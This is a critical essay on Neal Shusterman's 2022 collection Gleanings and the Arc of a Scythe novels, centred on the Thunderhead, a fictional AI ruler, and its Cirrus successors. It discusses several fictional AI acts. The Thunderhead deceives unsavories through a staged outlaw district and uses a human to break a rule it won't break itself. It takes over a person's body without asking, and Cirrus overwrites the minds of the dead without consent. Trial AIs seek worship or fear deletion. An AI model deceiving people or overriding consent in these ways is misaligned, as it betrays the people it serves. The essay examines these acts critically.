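# Gleanings (2022) and later stories of the Thunderhead, Neal Shusterman's benevolent AI ruler

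## The world of the Scythe novels and the place of Gleanings in it

*Gleanings: Stories from the Arc of a Scythe* is a 2022 collection of short fiction by the American novelist Neal Shusterman and six collaborators. It extends the Arc of a Scythe series, until then a trilogy of young adult novels: *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019). Most of the stories rely heavily on the novels and explain little, so readers need to know the premise first.

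In this future nobody dies of natural causes. Medicine has eliminated disease and can reset an old body to age twenty-five. Nanites, microscopic machines in the blood, dull pain almost as soon as it starts. A person killed by a fall from a roof is only "deadish", and a drone collects the body for revival. Hunger, poverty and most politics have also disappeared, because an artificial superintelligence called the Thunderhead runs the world well. It grew out of the cloud, the networked computing of the present day.

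Because people in the novels are immortal, the population can only grow. To limit it, scythes are licensed to kill people permanently. They call a killing a gleaning, and their self-governing order is the Scythedom. Each scythe takes the name of a historical figure, has a quota to fill, and can grant a year's immunity to anyone who kisses the scythe's ring. The Thunderhead could have done the killing itself but chose not to. In a passage that readers have copied into Goodreads' *Thunderhead Quotes*, it reasons that deciding who lives and who dies would have left it "both feared and adored, like emperor-gods of old", so it left the job to human beings, heroes and monsters alike.

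*Scythe* is about how humans do the job. Citra Terranova and Rowan Damisch, both sixteen, become apprentices to Scythe Faraday, a scrupulous man who tries to copy the death statistics of the mortal past. His opponent, Scythe Goddard, enjoys killing and stages massacres. Citra enters the order as Scythe Anastasia and helps Rowan escape, though the order had told her to glean him. Rowan then hunts corrupt scythes as Scythe Lucifer and burns their bodies so that nobody can revive them.

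### What the Thunderhead can and cannot do

The Thunderhead sees almost everything. In the opening chapter of *Thunderhead*, which Simon & Schuster offers as an excerpt, a scythe runs from an attacker through Omaha at night, and the cameras on every lamp post swivel to watch him. But the Thunderhead cannot see one patch of the Pacific, around the Kwajalein Atoll, and for centuries it does not notice the gap. The founders of the Scythedom locked a fail-safe away there in case their order became corrupt.

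It also runs nearly everything. By its own account, it speaks 6,909 living and dead languages and can hold more than fifteen billion conversations at once, giving each its full attention. It sends out the drones that fetch the deadish and the officers who stop ordinary citizens from hurting each other. It keeps people in jobs that machines could do because it considers an "illusion of purpose" necessary to a contented population. It also treats broken minds by overwriting them. *Thunderhead by Neal Shusterman*, The Bookish Elf's review of the second novel, highlights the Thunderhead's confession that the new person thanks it and that nobody else is left to grieve for the old one.

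The Thunderhead has no authority over the Scythedom. "Under no circumstances may I take action against the scythedom," it says in *Thunderhead*, and it may not even comment on what a scythe does. Scythes can search its records, but it does not talk to them. One scythe writes, in a passage from the first novel that LitCharts reproduces, that it does not exist for them as a mind. The separation also keeps it from protecting scythes. Rowan spends a year killing them across the continent, in full view of the cameras, and the Thunderhead never sends an officer to stop him. It also may not revive anyone a scythe has gleaned. When it sees a corrupt scythe act cruelly, it seeds the clouds somewhere in the world and makes it rain, which it calls the closest thing it has to tears.

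The Thunderhead also refuses to talk to unsavories, people officially marked as troublemakers, though it still feeds and heals them. This is a heavy penalty for someone who has had its voice for company since childhood. The Bookish Elf describes an Office of Unsavory Affairs, which the Thunderhead set up with deliberately dreadful queues to give people who need to defy a system one worth despising.

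The last limit is that the Thunderhead keeps its own laws, even when keeping them hurts people it loves. It does not lie, and it leaves its enemies alone. "Formidable", a story in *Gleanings* (Shusterman, 2022), gives an example from the early years of its rule. A leftover US president named Hinton orders army engineers to start dismantling the Thunderhead's servers. The Thunderhead does not try to stop them and builds new servers elsewhere, which creates thousands of jobs for people who want to work. It has also offered Hinton, like earlier presidents, a friendly exile anywhere on Earth with his cabinet and their families, on the one condition that he hold no political power. He refuses, and the Thunderhead takes no further action.

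The origin of these limits is a little unclear. The Thunderhead itself decided not to kill. The Bookish Elf likewise treats the two silences as a rule the Thunderhead wrote for itself and will not break. SuperSummary's *The Toll*, a study guide to the third novel, instead describes pacts with the founding scythes and includes the ban on reviving the gleaned among them. The distinction matters by the end of the trilogy because a promise binds only the party that made it.

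The Thunderhead keeps its laws strictly, so it reads them closely. It may not talk to a scythe or a scythe's apprentice, but this rule doesn't cover people who are temporarily dead, or "deadish". When Citra jumps from a building in the first novel, the Thunderhead speaks to her while she is deadish and gives her a clue that leads her to Faraday, who has faked his own death. In the second novel, it speaks to Rowan during one of his many deaths at Goddard's hands and tells him that he has a 39% chance of making a difference in the world.

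The fullest example is Greyson Tolliver. His parents took little interest in him, so the Thunderhead more or less raised him, and at eighteen his greatest wish is to become a Nimbus agent, one of the human officials who work for it. Early in his training, an agent called Traxler summons him for what he describes as a reminder of the rules. According to SuperSummary's *Thunderhead*, Traxler tells him that there is a credible threat to the lives of Scythes Curie and Anastasia, that the Thunderhead can do nothing about it, and that any academy student who warned them would be permanently expelled. Nobody asks Greyson to do anything, but he works out what Traxler is implying and throws himself in front of Curie's car to spring the trap in the road ahead, which leaves him deadish. After he is revived, he is permanently expelled and becomes an unsavory, so the Thunderhead, the one voice he has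 relied on all his life, stops speaking to him.

Later, alone in a chapel, Greyson begs for a sign that the Thunderhead has not abandoned him. The Thunderhead, which narrates this moment, observes that the law forbids direct communication with an unsavory but contains nothing "against signs and wonders". It uses the power grid to turn off the whole city's lights for 1.3 seconds, but Greyson has his eyes shut too tightly to see it.

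The scene is touching and rather alarming. The same law that forbids a single kind word to one boy permits a blackout over everyone around him. The briefing with Traxler had worked on the same principle, and there somebody else suffered so that the Thunderhead could keep its record clean. It needed a person to break a rule that it would not break itself, chose one who loved it, and then penalized that person for doing so.

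### How the trilogy ends

At the end of *Thunderhead*, Goddard sinks Endura, the artificial island where the Scythedom has its seat and the Thunderhead has no power. The Scythedom's supreme council dies in the water. Citra and Rowan also die, in a sealed vault, but a salvage crew later recovers and revives them. The Thunderhead screams through every loudspeaker on Earth, then marks everyone except Greyson as unsavory. By its own rule, it can now speak only to him. The Bookish Elf sees something of a sulk in this punishment, and SuperSummary's guide calls the silence a ruse to cover a secret plan; both readings fit the story.

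In *The Toll* the silence lasts for years. Greyson becomes a prophet to the Tonists, a religious movement that reveres sound, while Goddard makes himself master of North America and slaughters Tonists by the thousand. On the atoll in its former blind spot, the Thunderhead has people build 42 starships and creates a successor, Cirrus, to travel with them. Cirrus never made any promise to the founding scythes, so it may speak to scythes and revive the gleaned, and the ships carry thousands of dead Tonists as future colonists alongside living volunteers. They take off under fire from Goddard, with Citra and Rowan aboard one of them. Faraday then sets off the founders' fail-safe, which destroys the scythes' rings and releases diseases that will return every twenty years and kill 5% of humanity each time, so the world hardly needs scythes anymore. The Thunderhead also loses Greyson. It had briefly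 taken over the body of Jerico Soberanis, the salvage captain Greyson loves, without asking, to feel what being human is like. Simon Teen's *The Ultimate Arc of a Scythe Recap You Need Before Reading Gleanings* (2022) recounts how Greyson, who had once suffered the Thunderhead's silence, resolves never to speak to it again.

### The collection

Simon & Schuster published the 432-page *Gleanings* on 8 November 2022, and Walker Books published a British edition the same year. It is a companion volume with no single plot. The Bookish Elf's *Gleanings* (2026) counts thirteen pieces: a poem by Shusterman's daughter Joelle, four stories he co-wrote, and eight he wrote alone. His co-authors are Michael H. Payne, David Yoon, Michelle Knowlden, and, working together, his son Jarrod Shusterman and Sofía Lapuente.

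The stories run from the early days of the Scythedom, when there was still a president in Washington, to the arrival of one of the ships at a moon after 334 years. They are not in chronological order. The third piece features Rowan as Scythe Lucifer, and the seventh goes back to an art teacher born before revival ended natural death.

| Piece | Author | What it is about | Part of the Thunderhead or a Cirrus |
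|---|---|---|---|
| "The First Swing" | Joelle Shusterman | Poem in the joint voice of the scythes | None |
| "Formidable" | Neal Shusterman | How the young Scythe Curie made her name | Thunderhead, in the background |
| "Never Work with Animals" | Shusterman and Payne | A cruel scythe adopts a dog cleverer than he is | No major part |
| "A Death of Many Colors" | Shusterman | Halloween in a town that thinks scythes are a hoax | Thunderhead, as narrator |
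| "Unsavory Row" | Shusterman | A grieving girl among the unsavories of Washington | Thunderhead, through its agents |
| "A Martian Minute" | Shusterman | Goddard's youth on Mars | Thunderhead, in conversation with him |
| "The Mortal Canvas" | Shusterman and Yoon | Art students compete for a year's immunity | No major part |
| "Cirri" | Shusterman | A voyage on one of the starships | A Cirrus, as narrator |
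| "Anastasia's Shadow" | Shusterman | Citra's brother Ben trains in secret as a scythe | No major part |
| "The Persistence of Memory" | Shusterman, Jarrod Shusterman and Lapuente | Two rival scythes in Barcelona | No major part |
| "Meet Cute and Die" | Shusterman | A romance, with a scythe aunt and a catapult in the way | No major part |
| "Perchance to Glean" | Shusterman and Knowlden | Scythes hunt through a communal dream in Antarctica | No major part |
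| "A Dark Curtain Rises" | Shusterman | A woman wakes on another world | A Cirrus, as guide |

The Thunderhead is absent from so many of these stories because of its treaty with the scythes, and some of what happens without it is very dark. SuperSummary's *Gleanings (arc of a Scythe, #3.5)* describes several cases. In "Anastasia's Shadow" the scythes who train Ben choose a massage therapist, Raj, to suit his tastes, and Ben falls in love with him. He then realises that they mean Raj to be the loved one whom an apprentice must kill in the final test. Ben never has to take the test, but when he meets Raj again in St. Petersburg, Raj has a new name and another man's memories and does not know him. "The Mortal Canvas" is gentler and is about what immortality does to art. A student paints a nude that a scythe judges to be the last work of mortal art, because only real fear of death could have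 produced it, but the prize goes to a classmate with some popular digital filters. The scythe had come all along to kill their elderly teacher. She says that her life is complete, and the scythe kills her with a poisoned fingertip.

"Formidable" matters most for the history of the Thunderhead's rule. Curie, a nineteen-year-old newcomer mocked by the other scythes, argues that the Thunderhead must respect the old government's freedom to make trouble but that scythes need not. Two months later, she bluffs her way into the White House and gleans President Hinton and his whole cabinet. Scythes around the world follow her example until the last nations dissolve. The Thunderhead had made human government obsolete but declined to abolish it, and could neither order nor prevent the killings that ended it.

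## The Thunderhead as narrator, stage manager and adviser in three stories

### "A Death of Many Colors"

The Thunderhead watches another killing in "A Death of Many Colors", and this time it narrates the story. The story is set in a small town in MidMerica, the middle of the old United States. The Arc of Scythe Wiki's fan-written page *A Death of Many Colors* dates it to not long before the sinking of Endura. The families in this town believe that scythes are a hoax. Judging by the reading guide that Rose Brock, who teaches library science, wrote for Simon & Schuster, they also believe that the Thunderhead has brainwashed everybody else.

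On All Hallows' Eve, seventeen-year-old Dax Robinson gives a party, and a girl called Journé arrives in angel wings. She says she comes from Tasmania, which is a clue that the wings are part of her body. Tasmania is one of the "charter regions" where the Thunderhead tries out different ways of living, and according to TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of plot devices, it asks everyone there to choose a biological alteration. Journé is really Scythe Sojourner Truth, newly ordained, and she has come to glean Dax. In SuperSummary's account, she grabs him and drops him from more than 300 feet, and the crowd applauds because it thinks the fall is part of the festivities. Normally a drone would collect someone who fell like that, and they would recover in a few days. No drone comes for Dax, because the Thunderhead does not collect people who have been gleaned.

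Shusterman described the story in The Nerd Daily's *Q&A* as "a bit of an homage" to Edgar Allan Poe's 1842 tale "The Masque of the Red Death". In it, a plague is emptying the country, and Prince Prospero shuts himself up in an abbey with a thousand healthy friends, who weld the gates shut. Some months later he gives a masked ball in seven rooms, each in its own colour, the last black with blood-red windows. At midnight the guests notice a stranger dressed as a victim of the plague. Prospero chases the figure through the rooms with a dagger and falls dead in front of it. The guests seize the stranger, find nobody inside the costume, and all die.

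Shusterman keeps Poe's party and the costume that turns out not to be one, and his title presumably refers to Poe's coloured rooms. Unlike Prospero's friends, who trust in iron gates, Dax's neighbours trust in an opinion. Poe's revellers understand at the end what has come among them, but Dax's don't, and they clap.

Making the Thunderhead the narrator also resolves an old puzzle about Poe's story. Poe's narrator occasionally says "I", yet everyone in the abbey dies, so it is hard to see who could be telling the tale. In Shusterman's version, the Thunderhead was never in danger. It says it tells the story because it saw the events happen, having "millions of eyes in millions of places".

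Brock asks her readers whether they have any reason to doubt this narrator. They have very little reason to doubt its facts, since the narration of "Formidable" describes the Thunderhead as "incapable of lying". But it has a stake in the story, because the characters have been calling it a liar and it is now telling everyone what happened to them as a result.

The Thunderhead seems to have tried telling them the truth. Goodreads' *Gleanings Quotes* includes a line, copied by readers, about people who find it easier to believe "that scythes aren't real, and that I am a liar" than to admit they are wrong about the world. Nobody there has identified the speaker, but it is by far most likely to be the Thunderhead. In a related line, someone who has studied human nature says that "truth and conviction are not comfortable bedfellows". If both lines belong to this story, the Thunderhead had already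 found that honesty has limits as a tool of government. Once people have decided that it lies, they take anything it tells them as more evidence of the hoax, but the missing drone is harder for them to explain away.

Scythe Truth has less patience than the Thunderhead. She accuses Dax and everyone close to him of spreading lies, which she says the Scythedom "will not tolerate". She allows that he may not be the father of the falsehood but places him in the family, which suggests that he learned it at home. She uses gleaning to punish a boy for what he says, although the Thunderhead had tolerated the same talk, some of it aimed at the Thunderhead itself, for as long as the town cared to go on. The Thunderhead also tolerated President Hinton in "Formidable", and he too died at the hands of a scythe who did not. Its tolerance protects no one in either story because it cannot make the scythes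 show the same restraint.

The Thunderhead could probably have done more. Gale, an educational publisher, is not quite right when it writes in its blurb for the second novel, "All it can do is observe," because the Thunderhead got word of the plot against Scythes Curie and Anastasia to Greyson Tolliver. Dax was an ordinary citizen whom it could speak to at any hour, and a remark about the guest list would hardly have been bolder than that.

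The best argument for not warning Dax is the quota. A scythe who misses one victim has to find another, so a warning would have moved the death to somebody else in the town or the next one along. Saving Curie and Anastasia didn't shift a death onto anyone else. The quota gives an impartial steward a decent reason not to play favourites in nearly every gleaning in the series, but it fits this one less well. Truth chose Dax for his opinions, and a steward that believes in the freedom to disrupt might think it worth preventing a death on those grounds, even if the number of deaths stayed the same.

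The first novel gives a reason for keeping the Thunderhead out of such decisions altogether. LitCharts' *Scythe Goddard Quotes in Scythe* reproduces the passage, which says that taking a life was "an act of conscience and consciousness" and that nobody could prove the Thunderhead had either. "A Death of Many Colors" makes that doubt less convincing. As narrator, the Thunderhead picks one boy's death out of everything it has ever seen and shapes it after an old horror story, so it at least appears to have both.

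### "Unsavory Row"

A gleaning also sets off "Unsavory Row", but this story follows someone left behind. Kila Whitlock (the publisher's guide spells it Wittlock) is a model student until a scythe gleans her brother Kohl, a boy who also appears in the trilogy. She has no one she can usefully be angry with, because scythes are accountable to no one and the Thunderhead, which answers everyone's questions, is not allowed to discuss them. So she behaves badly enough to become an unsavory and ends up in Washington, D.C., in a small gang, or "pod", led by SpiderMaw, who holds the highest unsavory rank, Apocalyte.

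The Row is a street of what the Arc of a Scythe Wiki calls AWFul clubs, short for Anachronistic Wish Fulfillment. The Thunderhead curates all such clubs, and each offers a kind of misconduct that the rest of the world has mostly given up. At the Gallery de Bäsch, customers smash replicas of artworks. The wiki's list of known clubs, some of them in other cities, also includes a restaurant where customers mistreat the waiters, an overpriced clothes shop that encourages shoplifting, and a fight club that sends a few people to a revival center each night.

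Kila works this out, at least partly because the supposedly critical facility runs on toy batteries, a detail The Bookish Elf picks out as the sharpest joke about institutions in the series. Maw, the great outlaw, is part of the staging too, and is really a Nimbus agent, one of the Thunderhead's own officials. Kila stabs Maw with a shard of crystal so that something real happens, and Maw grins and tells her she will make a great Apocalyte one day.

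There are good reasons for the arrangement. Some people want to break things, and a world without hunger, war or disease gives them little reason to. In United By Pop's interview *Neal Shusterman on Gleanings, The Arc of a Scythe, upcoming projects* (2022), Shusterman said that the series is about "the consequences of the world going right", and Unsavory Row is one of those consequences. The paintings are copies, and the fighters wake up again. According to TV Tropes, the clubs suit both the unsavories who like hitting people and those who enjoy being beaten. Most cities today handle the same appetites less well, with police and prisons.

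For Kila in particular, the Row may be kinder than the truth. Her real quarrel is with the Scythedom, and from the seventeenth floor it would look like one she cannot win.

In so broad a view, some smashed replicas and one wounded agent are minor harms compared with the benefit of keeping her away from people who kill for a living.

The problem is that the scheme depends on Kila not knowing about it. Customers of a shop that encourages shoplifting can soon guess the rules of the game. But somebody had to set up the facility with the toy batteries so that its attackers would believe they were doing damage, and the attack is worth nothing to them unless they believe it. Lying means stating what one thinks is false, whereas deceiving means deliberately causing a false belief, which doesn't require stating anything. The Thunderhead doesn't speak to unsavories, so it never lies to Kila, who is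 deceived by what Maw tells her and by the toy batteries. The Thunderhead avoids lying here much as it did with Greyson, by having a human do what it would not do in its own voice.

In "Formidable", the servers that President Hinton's engineers remove are real, and he is free to see the new ones going up elsewhere and draw his own conclusions, whereas Kila gets a dummy. Neither of them is a danger to the Thunderhead, so safety cannot fully explain why it treats them differently.

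The Thunderhead also offers an alternative to pretence. According to TV Tropes, it runs Texas as a "benevolent anarchy" with very few rules. People who find its care stifling can move there and have less of it, and nobody needs to build a false power supply for them. Texas might not satisfy an unsavory, since nobody can defy a ruler by accepting its offer of fewer rules. But in that case no honest arrangement could, and the Thunderhead has chosen to let unsavories feel defiant without actually defying it.

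The ending makes the case against it stronger, I think, than the toy batteries do.

Stabbing Maw is the only thing Kila does that nobody arranged for her, and Maw takes it as a sign that she could make a good agent. Maw, who has already renamed her Killa, tells a technician, "Killa's like me." If other Apocalytes are agents too, those who see through the show are rewarded with a job staging it for the next angry newcomer. Greyson wanted to be a Nimbus agent and became an unsavory, while Kila seems to be going from unsavory to agent. Her anger about her brother's death still hasn't reached anyone who could have spared him.

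### "A Martian Minute"

Carson Lusk's resentment does far more damage. He is seventeen, lives in the Mars colony, and will grow up to be Scythe Goddard. Shusterman told The Nerd Daily that he loved exploring Goddard as "a creepy, vindictive teen".

The Arc of a Scythe Wiki describes the life Carson wants to leave. The colonists live under a dome with two coffeehouses. Carson and his parents work at an array of fifty-two drills, each named after a playing card. The only college teaches little besides farming and mining, and his family is due to move to an even smaller outpost. Ships come every two Earth years. The colony saw four such seasons before it ended, so it lasted about eight years, and Carson is old enough to remember Earth.

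He applies to universities there, and his parents withdraw the applications. Then a ship brings Underscythe Xenocrates, the first scythe to set foot on Mars, and Carson's best friend, Acher Yost, gets the job of valet to him. During a dust storm, Carson traps Acher in a mining drill and takes his place. The Bookish Elf calls this a slow murder, while SuperSummary describes Acher as only deadish, which would mean he could be revived. Xenocrates then offers Carson refuge on Earth if he will sabotage the colony's fusion reactor. The explosion kills nearly 10,000 people, including Carson's parents, and fire is one of the few things in this world that makes revival impossible. Carson is among the 97 survivors who escape on a departing cargo ship.

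While Carson is still looking for a way out, the Thunderhead tells him, in a line Brock quotes, that when he is truly ready to go back to Earth, "I'm sure a means will present itself." The Thunderhead is telling an impatient boy to wait and hinting that he is not ready yet. This would be harmless advice from a guidance counsellor. Unfortunately, the means that appears is a scythe.

The remark would be good advice for almost anyone else in the dome, but Carson might also have heard more in it than the Thunderhead intended. People in these books are used to a ruler that arranges things and hints at them afterwards. Greyson based an act of self-sacrifice on a hint. Carson already thinks he deserves better, so he could take "a means will present itself" as a promise and whatever came along as its fulfilment.

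The Thunderhead knew that Carson wanted to leave, because he talked to it about leaving. How much it knew about the thoughts behind that talk is less clear. The Bookish Elf points out that the story stays entirely inside Carson's head, which "keeps producing perfectly reasonable sentences", and the Thunderhead would have heard those same sentences. Readers of "A Death of Many Colors" see what the Thunderhead sees, but in the Mars story they see Carson's private thoughts, which no camera could have shown it.

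It is harder to judge whether the Thunderhead knew about the killing in the dust storm and the bargain with Xenocrates. The wiki lists it among the colony's residents, and because a radio signal takes at least three minutes to get from Mars to Earth, a Thunderhead that chats with people under the dome presumably has part of its mind there. Even so, it may not have had a camera on every drill. *The Toll* offers some evidence that it didn't know. According to TV Tropes, the Thunderhead is still adding to its proof in that book that Goddard has been sabotaging space travel, and it would have had less to piece together if it had watched him do it on Mars. On the other hand, the Thunderhead declares "I make no mistakes" in the second novel, in a line Simon & Schuster uses to advertise the book, and ten thousand deaths under its care would be a lot to miss.

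If the Thunderhead did know, it could have kept Carson away from the reactor or alerted the chief engineer. The treaty barred it from interfering with Xenocrates, but Carson was only a valet, not yet a scythe or an apprentice, and the Thunderhead routinely stops ordinary citizens from hurting each other. A very strict reader of the treaty might reply that Carson was acting for a scythe, so obstructing him would have counted as obstructing the scythe. But the Thunderhead was not so strict when Curie and Anastasia were in danger. SuperSummary describes Greyson as acting on its suggestion when he went to warn them. If it could read the treaty loosely to help two scythes, it is hard to see how it could refuse to do so for a whole colony, and this is perhaps the best reason to think that it did not know.

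The Thunderhead had an easier chance to intervene earlier, when no scythe was involved and no law stood in the way. Carson, a clever, unhappy boy, wanted a place at a university on another planet, and his parents had blocked it. The Thunderhead could have talked to them or found him a berth on the next ship. It may have had good reasons not to overrule a family, and few unhappy teenagers go on to do anything as extreme as blowing up a reactor. Still, it advised him to wait, and Xenocrates offered him a way home.

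On Earth, Carson asks to become a scythe, and the Arc of a Scythe Wiki records that Xenocrates takes him on as an apprentice. This puts him beyond the Thunderhead's reach. He names himself Robert Goddard after the father of rocketry, a cruel choice for someone who has just ended the settlement of Mars. The motive for ending it was probably that people who can move to other planets have less need of scythes. Xenocrates rises to High Blade, the head of a regional Scythedom, and benefits from the bargain for a long time. At Endura, he drowns himself to avoid being eaten by Goddard's sharks.

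## The Thunderhead's offspring on other worlds

### How the Thunderhead made Cirrus

Scythes destroyed the Mars settlement and, according to TV Tropes' *Arc of a Scythe*, a space colony called New Hope. By the time of *The Toll*, most people think leaving Earth has been tried and doesn't work. Even Sykora, who oversees the launch pads on the Kwajalein Atoll, is sceptical. The Thunderhead therefore builds its forty-two ships where the scythes are not looking, and it makes a new AI to run them.

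The Thunderhead develops its successor by trial and error. Between the chapters of *The Toll*, it interviews one trial version after another and deletes each of them. According to TV Tropes, several want humanity to worship them or think that being all-powerful entitles them to do as they like. Others are more sympathetic. Iteration 9,000,349 is afraid of being deleted, and in a passage that SuperSummary quotes, the Thunderhead consoles it by saying that "it is the nature of life to fear its own end." The Thunderhead thinks the fear proves that the iteration is alive, but deletes it anyway. The Bookish Elf's *The Toll by Neal Shusterman* calls the later transcripts "close to unbearable".

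The Thunderhead, which would not take a human life, ends more than ten million lives it created. Cirrus is untroubled by this, an easier view for it to hold because it is the version that survives. In a speech reproduced on the fan-written Fandom wiki page *Cirrus Alpha*, it compares the lost versions to the countless prospective lives that perish in every species so that one can thrive, and says they were needed "in order to get to me".

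Iteration 10,241,177 identifies what was missing, telling the Thunderhead that it cannot evolve without an intimate connection to its origins, the biological beings who made it. The Thunderhead acts on this advice when it takes over Jerico's body, and Cirrus comes out of that experience. Cirrus, which is named after a high, thin cloud, explains that it is "the cloud that rises above the storm".

According to SuperSummary, Scythe Faraday realises on the atoll that the Thunderhead originally meant the ships to undo gleaning, by carrying the gleaned to other planets and reviving them there. Scythes could have gone on killing without anyone being lost for good. By launch day the Thunderhead has given up hope for the people of Earth, and the ships have become an escape. Each has room for thirty living volunteers and carries about a thousand dead Tonists and a server holding a copy of Cirrus.

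### "Cirri"

Cirrus 23 narrates "Cirri" on the way to the planet Wolf 1061c. Its passengers include Loriana Barchok, the former Nimbus agent who supervised the building of the ships. All forty-two copies of Cirrus were identical at launch, but they grow apart as they have different experiences.

The Cirruses may not communicate in any meaningful way until the last of them has arrived. The farthest destination, Kepler-186f, is 1,683 years away, while Rowan and Citra's ship lands after 117. Their Cirrus will have governed a planet for more than fifteen centuries before it can have a meaningful exchange with another.

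Fandom reports that Shusterman explained the ban to readers in September 2025. He wanted each Cirrus to serve its own people rather than its own interests, and to prevent contamination between colonies. The first reason implies that AIs in regular contact might start to care more about each other's concerns than their passengers'. The second makes the ban a kind of quarantine, so that if one Cirrus comes to believe in ruling by fear, the idea can't spread to other planets.

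Because of the quarantine, a Cirrus that goes wrong has no equal to point out the error. The quarantine also doesn't protect against a fault that was there from the start, since all forty-two copies would share it. The only safeguard against such a fault was the Thunderhead's long series of interviews, which the Thunderhead judged alone.

Cirrus 23 hears from three siblings whose voyages have failed, so farewells evidently don't count as meaningful communication. Most of what readers know about the fleet comes from these messages and the end of *The Toll*. The table is based on the list on Fandom, with travel times from SuperSummary, including its guide to *Gleanings*.

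| Ship | Destination | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two ships, numbers unknown | Unknown | Goddard's missiles destroyed them at launch |
| Cirrus 12 | Proxima Centauri b | Life support failed through human error |
| Cirrus 19 | Unknown | An interstellar rock hit the ship |
| Cirrus 37 | Unknown | Life on board broke down socially |
| Cirrus 23 | Wolf 1061c | Arrived |
| Rowan and Citra's ship | TRAPPIST-1e | Arrived after 117 years |
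| The ship with Scythe Curie's memories | A moon of K2-18b | Arrived after 334 years |
| Sister Astrid's ship | Kepler-186f | Arrived; the planned voyage was 1,683 years |

The other thirty-three are unaccounted for. Cirrus 12 did not reach its destination, even though it was headed for Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun.

In each of the three failures, the Cirrus had to destroy its own ship. Fandom quotes four conditions that require this: nobody on board is alive, the ship is damaged beyond repair, the destination turns out to have intelligent life, or the community on board becomes "irreversibly toxic". A Cirrus cannot break these rules, just as the Thunderhead could not break its own laws. The Thunderhead's offspring therefore have obligations that it never had, although its promises to the scythes do not bind them.

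The rule about an empty ship destroys a thousand bodies that could have been revived, which looks wasteful, but it ensures that no Cirrus can land alone and fill a planet entirely with people it has picked. Somebody who boarded alive or was born on the way has to be there too.

The rule about toxic communities is harder to defend. As worded, it applies even while the passengers are alive. The Thunderhead refused to decide who lives and who dies, yet under this rule a Cirrus may have to judge that a few dozen quarrelling people are past saving and blow up the ship with them inside. The stated reason is that a civilization cannot grow from a bad beginning. That might justify not reviving the dead on arrival, but it hardly justifies killing passengers who are still alive.

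Cirrus 23 is more interested in what comes after landing. It looks forward to becoming "the kindly, benevolent steward of an entire world, and not just a seed". Brock quotes this line in her reading guide and asks readers why the Cirri believe that humanity can't survive without them, and whether readers agree.

The Cirri are plainly right to act as stewards during the voyage. Without their help, thirty people could not look after a starship for centuries, and none of the dead would ever wake. But Cirrus 37's ship shows how little a steward can guarantee. Although the Thunderhead keeps billions of people on reasonable terms with each other, Cirrus 37 could not do the same for a single shipload.

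The argument is weaker once the settlers have landed. SuperSummary notes that in *The Toll* the Thunderhead tells Greyson that humanity "must be pushed out of the nest" if it is to grow, yet it sends an AI to look after the settlers on every planet. SuperSummary also reads the novel as teaching that authority should be spread among many hands. Forty-two rulers do spread it more widely than one, but each planet still gets a single ruler that nobody there elected, and its settlers have nowhere else to go.

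The Cirri need the settlers at least as much. Sister Astrid, a Tonist, is the clearest case. In the panic of the launch nobody else boards her ship, so for 1,683 years her Cirrus has one living passenger, and if she dies it must destroy itself. It promises to stay with her every step of the way, no doubt out of kindness, but it also has no choice. Even a Cirrus whose passengers live must wait until landing to do the job it was made for, without company of its own kind. Just before it was copied, the first Cirrus took comfort that it would "not be the only one of my kind", but under the ban the other Cirri are mostly beings it knows about and cannot talk to.

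Cirrus 23 does have Loriana on board. When she has a daughter on the ship, she names her Alethea-Mariela, after the last passenger of Cirrus 12 and a woman on Cirrus 37's ship. The Cirri may not influence each other, but Loriana still hears of their failures and draws on them for her daughter's name, a choice unrelated to government.

### "A Dark Curtain Rises"

The final story takes place on Prosperus, a green moon of the violet gas giant K2-18b, and it depends on a procedure from *The Toll*. The Thunderhead keeps recordings of people's memories, which can be put into a different person's body. Near the end of that novel, Scythe Rand uses one to bring back Rowan's friend Tyger Salazar. Goddard had earlier had his head attached to Tyger's body. Rand kills Goddard and puts Tyger's memories into the combined body, so Tyger wakes up with Goddard's face.

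Cirrus plans something similar for the Tonists. When the ships land, it will revive their bodies and give them the minds of other people, whom it and the Thunderhead consider better suited to settling a planet. According to SuperSummary, it doesn't use the Tonists' own minds because Tonists are not known to be adaptive. When Greyson first delivers the crates, he calls the contents colonists, and Loriana is astounded to learn that he means corpses.

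The Thunderhead regards this as lawful because Cirrus never promised not to revive the gleaned. The Thunderhead also had long practice in overwriting minds. Its legal reasoning is neat but doubtful, since someone who promises not to open a door and then builds a robot to open it has not clearly kept the promise. TV Tropes counts the replacement of the Tonists among the Thunderhead's "increasingly amoral actions".

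The woman who wakes on Prosperus has the memories of Scythe Marie Curie. Curie died at Endura, where she shut Citra and Rowan safely into a vault that could only be closed from outside, then gleaned herself before the sea could kill her. The woman's body had belonged to Jessica Wildblood, a Tonist killed in a purge. Scythes had gleaned both women, so the Thunderhead could not have revived either.

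Cirrus has to explain to her that she is on a moon, that the voyage took 334 years, and that there are no scythes and no gleaning there. The hardest thing to explain is that her hands are somebody else's. The Bookish Elf describes her as "walked gently to a conclusion" about who she now is. When she notices that Cirrus is holding something back, she objects that she is "not a delicate flower" and doesn't need protecting from the truth, "whatever that truth might be".

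Cirrus has good reason to tell her the truth slowly. She has just woken up, everyone she would ask for is centuries away, and if she learns suddenly that she is in a stranger's body, she may not take in much else. Doctors space out bad news for similar reasons. Cirrus is also delaying the truth rather than replacing it, unlike the Thunderhead in the staged outlaw district in Washington, where nobody planned to tell Kila unless she worked it out.

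But Curie is a strange person to treat this way. She killed people for about two centuries and ended the United States government at nineteen. If Cirrus knows her memories well enough to select them for a new world, it ought to know that she can bear to hear where they have gone. A delay also leaves her entirely dependent on Cirrus, whose own conduct is in question. A review quoted by Audible calls the scene a "mental conversation", so Cirrus appears to be giving her the facts a little at a time inside her own head, where she can't ask anyone else.

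Cirrus told her after the operation, and that matters more than how long it waited, because she can now decide what to call herself and how to live, but not whether to have this body.

Nobody asked for Jessica's consent either. Cirrus could have revived her as herself, so it is not a persuasive defence that she was dead and that her body, which would otherwise have gone to waste, now gives somebody a life. When Astrid learns of the plan in *The Toll*, she begs for one ship on which the dead can wake as themselves, and after some persuasion Cirrus agrees. On another ship, it puts the fatally injured Citra in the hold among the Tonists and promises Rowan that she will wake with her memories intact. In Jessica's case, Cirrus judged that the colony would do better with someone else. The Bookish Elf is right to include "identities overwritten without consent" in its warnings about the book.

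Consent is harder to apply to Curie. She chose her death, but her only alternative was drowning, so she wasn't turning down another life. It also isn't clear that the woman on Prosperus is Curie. Brock calls her a character who "both is and isn't". If she is Curie, Cirrus has done her an enormous favour without her permission. If she is a new person with Curie's memories, nobody could have asked her beforehand, just as parents can't ask a child whether it wants to be born.

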